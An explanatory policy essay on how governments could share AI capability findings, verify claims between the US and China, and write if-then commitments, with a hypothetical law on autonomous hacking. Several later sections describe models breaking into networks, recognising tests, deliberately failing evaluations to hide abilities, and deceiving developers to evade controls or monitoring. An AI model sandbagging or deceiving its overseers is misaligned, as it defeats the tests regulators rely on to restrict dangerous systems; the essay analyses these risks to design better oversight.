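Suppose US testers are the first to discover that an unreleased American model can take over the control systems of electricity companies. Other countries would want to know, but whether they found out would depend on how governments had organised the work.

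| Design | Who would join? | Who could block it? | What secrets must it handle? | What does a state without frontier developers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world body | Most small and middle-sized states | The US and China, by withholding models | Unreleased models from rival countries | A vote and equal access to findings |
| A club of capable states that publishes for the rest | Countries with strong testers | The developer's own government | Unreleased models, shared among a few allies | Free findings, but no say in the questions |
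| A common core of tests with national additions | Almost any country | For public models, nobody; for unreleased ones, the developer or its government | Few, if the core tasks are harmless | Comparable results, plus tests of its own |
| Linked bilateral channels | Pairs with something to trade | Either partner | Whatever the two agree to share | Little, unless a partner passes on a warning |

A world body would give Kenya the same right as France to hear about the danger to the grid. Governments could create one without American consent, much as they appointed the UN's scientific panel despite an American vote against it. But a majority vote wouldn't give inspectors access to an American laboratory. WAICO has a similar problem. It is open to all states and no member can veto its decisions, but China is its only member that is a leading developer of frontier AI. Secrecy would also be difficult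 in a world body, because its 193 members would include both the likely targets of an attack on a grid and some likely attackers.

A club could act faster. The UK and the US have good reasons to form one. AISI has about six times the budget of the US testing center, which gets $15 million a year, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, but it depends on American companies for the most advanced models. The two could confirm the finding, warn the utilities at risk, and publish a short statement once the developer had installed safeguards. But AISI's experience in September suggests that the club would last only as long as the White House wanted it to. Its members might also delay publication, because a weakness in a rival's grid can be useful to their own intelligence services.

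With a common core, every country would use the same tests for dangers that worry nearly all of them, such as hacking, then add its own. The EU could add tests that match its law, and Kenya could add tests in Swahili. Suppose 20 countries each want 50 tests, and 40 of the 50 are the same for everyone. Working separately, they would build 1,000 tests. If they shared the core, they would need 240 (40 + 20 × 10). They could use some of the effort saved to have a second institute repeat the most important tests.

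Publishing the core tasks would bring back the problem of models learning the answers. Countries could publish only the method and let each institute write new tasks from it, though the scores would then be harder to compare. If every country must approve the core, it may also shrink to tests that no country objects to, and a test of attacks on power grids could be one of the first removed. The core would not reveal the grid danger before release either, because most countries could test only the public version of the model, with its safeguards on.

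Bilateral channels are better for sharing secrets. The United States could tell Canada which control systems were vulnerable and tell nobody else. But an agreement between every pair of the Network's ten members would take 45 agreements, and covering every pair of UN members would take 18,528. A few countries would therefore hold most of the agreements. A country that receives a warning also often can't share it with a third, because intelligence services usually forbid their partners to pass on what they receive.

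Separate links could also harden into blocs. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure supplies of AI and chips. Kazakhstan joined it in June and became a founder of WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that members of its coalition could be excluded if they also join the rival Chinese system. If Washington enforced that warning, the few countries able to pass information between the two sides would have to choose one.

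The common core is the best place to start, because a government can join it without revealing secrets or giving up its own priorities. Governments would still need a small club or a few bilateral channels to deal with unreleased models. A world body could usefully call states together when a finding affects them all, and this part of the September proposal requires the least access to secrets.

### What can two rivals check?

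The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's test results, but they might need to agree on a finding, such as "some AI models can take over a well-secured company network without human help".

Each government first has to find out what its own companies know. Delo points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models. Washington could tell Beijing in good faith that no American model has a certain capability and be wrong.

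Some claims are much easier for a rival to check than others:

| Claim | Can a rival check it without seeing details of a closed model? |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model has a capability | Yes, by downloading and testing it |
| A closed model can solve a particular problem | Largely, by setting a new problem and checking the answer |
| An AI system found an unknown software flaw | Partly: the flaw can be confirmed, but a person might have found it |
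| An AI system attacked a company | Partly, from the victim's records |
| A closed model lacks a capability | No |
| The model tested is the best the country has | No |
| A human approved a military decision | No |

Open-weight models are the simplest case. The two governments could download the same model, run the same test and compare the scores. To confirm that their copies are identical, they could exchange cryptographic hashes, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if any part of it changes. But open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so the two governments might not confirm a danger until about half a year after it first appeared.

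Testing a closed model would require the other country to set it a challenge. China's testers could build a simulated company network with a secret code stored in its best-protected part. American staff would have their model break in and send back the code. If the model succeeded on 12 out of 12 different networks, China could say with 95% confidence that its success rate on networks of that kind was at least 78%, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. A tight time limit would make it harder to pass off human hackers' work as the model's.

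The two sides would have to agree on where to run the simulation. If it ran on American computers, staff could search the files for the code instead of breaking in, and if it ran on Chinese computers, China could record each step of the attack and learn the model's methods. A neutral country could run it and report only the result. Singapore is a plausible choice because it belongs to the Network and Pax Silica and has been considering an invitation to join WAICO, according to Sytnik. Both sides would still have to trust Singapore's staff and computers.

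A challenge can't show that a model is safe. If the Americans reported 12 failures, China couldn't tell whether the model was incapable or whether the staff had held it back or used a weaker one. To rule out the last two explanations, China would need access to the weights, the logs and the people who built the model, which the United States would almost certainly refuse. Rivals should therefore seek shared findings about what some models can do, and avoid any that depend on what the other side's models can't do.

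Even a successful challenge may be unattractive because it would advertise a weapon. Companies in the same country have also found it hard to test one another. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026, although public models contain far fewer secrets than unreleased ones.

Risk models would be an easier place to start, since two governments can work through how an accident might happen without showing each other any AI system. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see cybersecurity and crisis communication as promising areas for cooperation. Military AI needs risk models too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that there were still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could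 start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officials could write some together. For instance, they could work out what each side would do in the first hour after an AI system broke into a military network, and what each would need to hear from the other to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

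## How should findings be turned into binding commitments?

If two governments agree that some AI models can take over a company network, they still have to decide what developers must do about it. One option is an if-then commitment, under which developers must hold back any model with a named capability until a named safeguard is ready. Governments can agree on this before they know when such a model will arrive. But the commitment is unlikely to last once new evidence appears unless they also settle who judges that evidence, what happens when it is unclear and how the rule can change.

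Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. The commitment applies if a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

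Settling these details in advance gives evaluators a clear question to answer and shows a company's security staff what they have to build. Karnofsky also hopes that companies will compete to develop good safeguards if they can't sell powerful models without them. He discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. This is relevant because the paper recommends letting companies try out voluntary commitments before governments impose any.

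### Agreeing on the response but not the date

People can support the same if-then commitment even if they disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will appear. Suppose two legislators agree that a capability would do 100 units of harm and that a safeguard costing 10 units would prevent it. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the capability will appear, and the other thinks 5%. If a bill required the safeguard immediately, the first legislator would expect a net gain of 70 (80 − 10) and the second a net loss of 5 (5 − 10). If the bill required it only once the capability appeared, they would expect gains of 72 and 4.5, which are 80% and 5% of the net benefit of 90 (100 − 10). Both would still expect to gain if testing for the capability cost 1 unit.

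The legislators do need to agree on how bad the harm would be and whether the safeguard would work, and the tests have to detect the capability in time. The agreement is also politically weak because the second legislator voted for a safeguard they never expected to be needed. If the capability appears, they may want to renegotiate, so the terms should be hardest to weaken at that point.

### What should trigger the duty?

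The main laws in force start from the computing power used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts any later retraining by the developer toward it. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not California's.

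Developers can work out their computing needs before training begins, so they know early whether a rule based on a computing threshold will apply to them. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed it, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model may stay below it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Koessler and colleagues' advice to use computing power only as a first filter therefore seems sound.

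SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A developer of frontier models with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that defines its thresholds and describes its safeguards, and must then comply with it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. A company that ignores its own threshold now breaks the law. But it can set the threshold high, or change it later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

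In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific if-then commitments, and guessed that the practices might be mature enough in about two years. That time has passed, and neither law yet names a capability and the safeguard required when a model has it.

A trigger also has to apply early enough. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a duty that began at release would not have covered them. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models they never release publicly. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries, normally every three months. A rule on hacking should apply as soon as a developer runs the model as an agent, since that is when the model can first attack something.

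### Who decides, and who has to prove it?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly leaves these decisions to the company. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it and Meta has not. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

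The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these responsibilities makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague is dealing with a risk, but the people assigned all answer to a company that wants to sell the model.

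The Commission can check developers' work. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, including questions about independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But if a finding would bring burdensome duties, an outside assessor should make it rather than the developer.

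The AI Act is clearer about the burden of proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but if it can't demonstrate this, the model stays classified as a systemic risk. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to justify that designation using criteria in an annex to the Act.

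The burden of proof matters most when the results are inconclusive. Suppose a rule covers any model that can take over a test network in at least 5% of attempts, and an assessor makes 60 attempts. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, one success keeps the model under the rule. If the government has to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, it needs seven successes. With one to six successes, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

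| Model's true success rate | Chance the rule covers it if the developer bears the burden | Chance if the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 99.8% | 39% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 97% |

If the developer must prove that a model is below the threshold, the rule would often restrict models that are well below it, but if the government must prove that a model is above it, the rule would usually fail to restrict a model that succeeds twice as often as the threshold allows. The standard of proof should rise with the cost of the measure, so the developer should bear the burden of proof for temporary restrictions and the government should bear it for permanent or very expensive ones.

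More testing would make the choice of rule less important. With 600 attempts, either rule would almost always give the right answer for all three models. That would cost about $30,000 at the price of the Zero Energy runs, or $300,000 if failed attempts cost ten times as much. But extra attempts won't help if the model is deliberately failing.

### Deadlines, reviews and ways out

Legislators can make a duty start on a fixed date or when the tools for complying are ready. The EU recently postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and medical devices, partly because technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, apply whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can delay the duty by working slowly on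 a standard. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to change the law again or let rules take effect that companies may not know how to follow. A frontier AI rule could avoid this by requiring a simpler, temporary safeguard until the full one is ready.

The EU and California each have half of a good review clause. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new act of parliament. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so "when necessary", which Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. But the Act sets no date for a review. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from February 2026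 listed the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. The version of the Act dated 27 July still has the original figure.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can adopt the changes. The review covers who comes under the law but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so a new kind of danger could stay outside the law even if every review were on time. A better clause would set a review date, include the list of dangers, and let a regulator adjust the thresholds within limits, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its controls without a new treaty.

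Loosening a rule should take longer than tightening it, because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than a release. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk must wait at least six months before asking for reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

### A commitment on autonomous hacking

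These parts fit together in a hypothetical national law on AI that can hack without human help. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can take over a well-secured company network without human help in at least 5% of attempts |
| Test | 60 attempts with safeguards off, on networks the developer has never seen |
| Who decides | The national AI institute, within 30 days; a separate regulator enforces the result |
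| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the rate is below 5% |
| Inconclusive result | Temporary safeguards: approved customers only, monitoring of every agent, no publication of weights |
| Deadline | Temporary safeguards from the first use as an agent, full safeguards before general release |
| Review | Every six months, and within 30 days of a serious incident |
| Loosening | New evidence, confirmed by a second institute |
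| Leaving | A 90-day exemption from the full safeguards if the institute finds that a rival is selling an equally capable model without them |

The full safeguards limit advanced hacking functions to vetted defenders and protect the model's weights from theft. A red team chosen by the institute has four weeks to try to bypass these safeguards. The law specifies the capability rather than a particular test, so the institute can replace the test when it becomes too easy. If the institute misses its own deadline, the developer may sell to approved customers under the temporary safeguards.

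In a clear pass, the model fails all 60 attempts. It also fails easier tasks that a takeover requires, such as gaining administrator access to one machine, and the transcripts contain no sign that it recognised it was being tested. The developer can then release the model, but the result expires after six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or gives it much better tools. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the institute first retrains the model as an attacker might and tests it again.

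If the model succeeds 41 times, the result is a clear fail, and the duty would apply no matter who bore the burden of proof. The developer can keep studying the model under the temporary safeguards but can't release it generally. If the red team gets through in the third week, the developer repairs the gap and the four weeks start again. If the developer objects that the test networks were unrealistic, it can make that case at the next review, but the duty applies in the meantime.

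In the third outcome, the model fails all 60 attempts, but in 18 of them it writes that it is probably in a test. Excluding those leaves 42 failures. Even if these are reliable, they show only that the success rate is below about 7%, which isn't enough to clear the model. They may not be reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The result is inconclusive, so the temporary safeguards stay.

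The institute then has another 30 days to make the networks look more like real ones, retrain the model to perform as well as it can, and check whether it can do the easier tasks. If the retrained model still can't do them, the institute can reasonably clear it. If the model takes over a network, the developer hasn't met its burden of proof. A successful attack counts even if the model detected that it was in a test. If doubt remains, the temporary safeguards continue until the six-month review.

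This default gives developers a reason to train models not to remark on being tested, because such remarks can lead to restrictions. The law should therefore require developers to declare whether they have trained a model on its working notes, and the institute should treat failures by such a model as inconclusive too. Honest developers will sometimes lose sales because of an ambiguous test, but the earlier calculation about waiting suggests that this is worthwhile as long as the temporary safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

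### Objections

Models may cross a threshold before anyone has built the safeguard. Developers can reduce this risk by acting at a warning level set below the dangerous one. Under its original policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic planned to test models each time the effective computing power used to train them grew fourfold, with a safety buffer of sixfold. The buffer has to match the time needed to build the safeguard. If that takes a year and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a danger expected at 40-hour tasks needs a warning at 5-hour tasks, three doublings earlier. Many harmless models would pass such a low level, so passing it should oblige a developer to start building the safeguard, but not yet to restrict the model. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the commitment is in effect a conditional ban, and legislators should say so when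 they vote on it.

Companies may also rewrite their promises when competition gets tougher, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to be too weak to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes the competitive pressure explicit, but it lets the company judge how close the rival is. In the hypothetical law, the institute makes that judgement, the exemption ends after 90 days and the temporary safeguards remain. A national law can't bind rivals abroad, though, and a government that fears falling behind another country could repeal it. Only an agreement that covers the main competitors would solve both problems.

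The developer might game the test by submitting a weaker version of the model or by training the model to fail similar tasks. Using unseen networks makes this harder, and the institute can buy access to the model after release and repeat some of the tests. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties for false statements work best if employees can safely report what they know. None of these measures would reliably catch a model that hides its abilities without its developer's knowledge, which is the main reason to treat suspicious failures as inconclusive.

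A trigger for hacking won't catch a danger nobody has thought of. Karnofsky concedes this but replies that many dangers call for the same safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Protecting weights helps with theft and misuse, but less with a model its own developer can't control. The AI Act has a broader remedy, because its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risk that no threshold describes. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so it is too early to say how well this works. If-then commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. For that kind of harm, Karnofsky thinks it may be best to watch for problems and respond.

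Some critics argue that models have already met the thresholds people imagined years ago, and that little happened. A commitment written in 2020 might have required developers to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive them or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things that at least look like this, and developers have carried on. One proposal is to act as if those commitments existed and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have installed them.

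The criticism is fair, because people can easily move an unwritten threshold as models approach it. But the proposed remedy has problems. People might have chosen many different thresholds in 2020, and critics can now pick the ones that models have met. "Appears to deceive" is also so vague that a single contrived experiment could satisfy it, and researchers might never agree on what should end the pause. Written thresholds have had more effect. For example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after deciding that it had reached the Critical level.

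SB 53 now requires developers to tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer's own framework determines what happens to the model.
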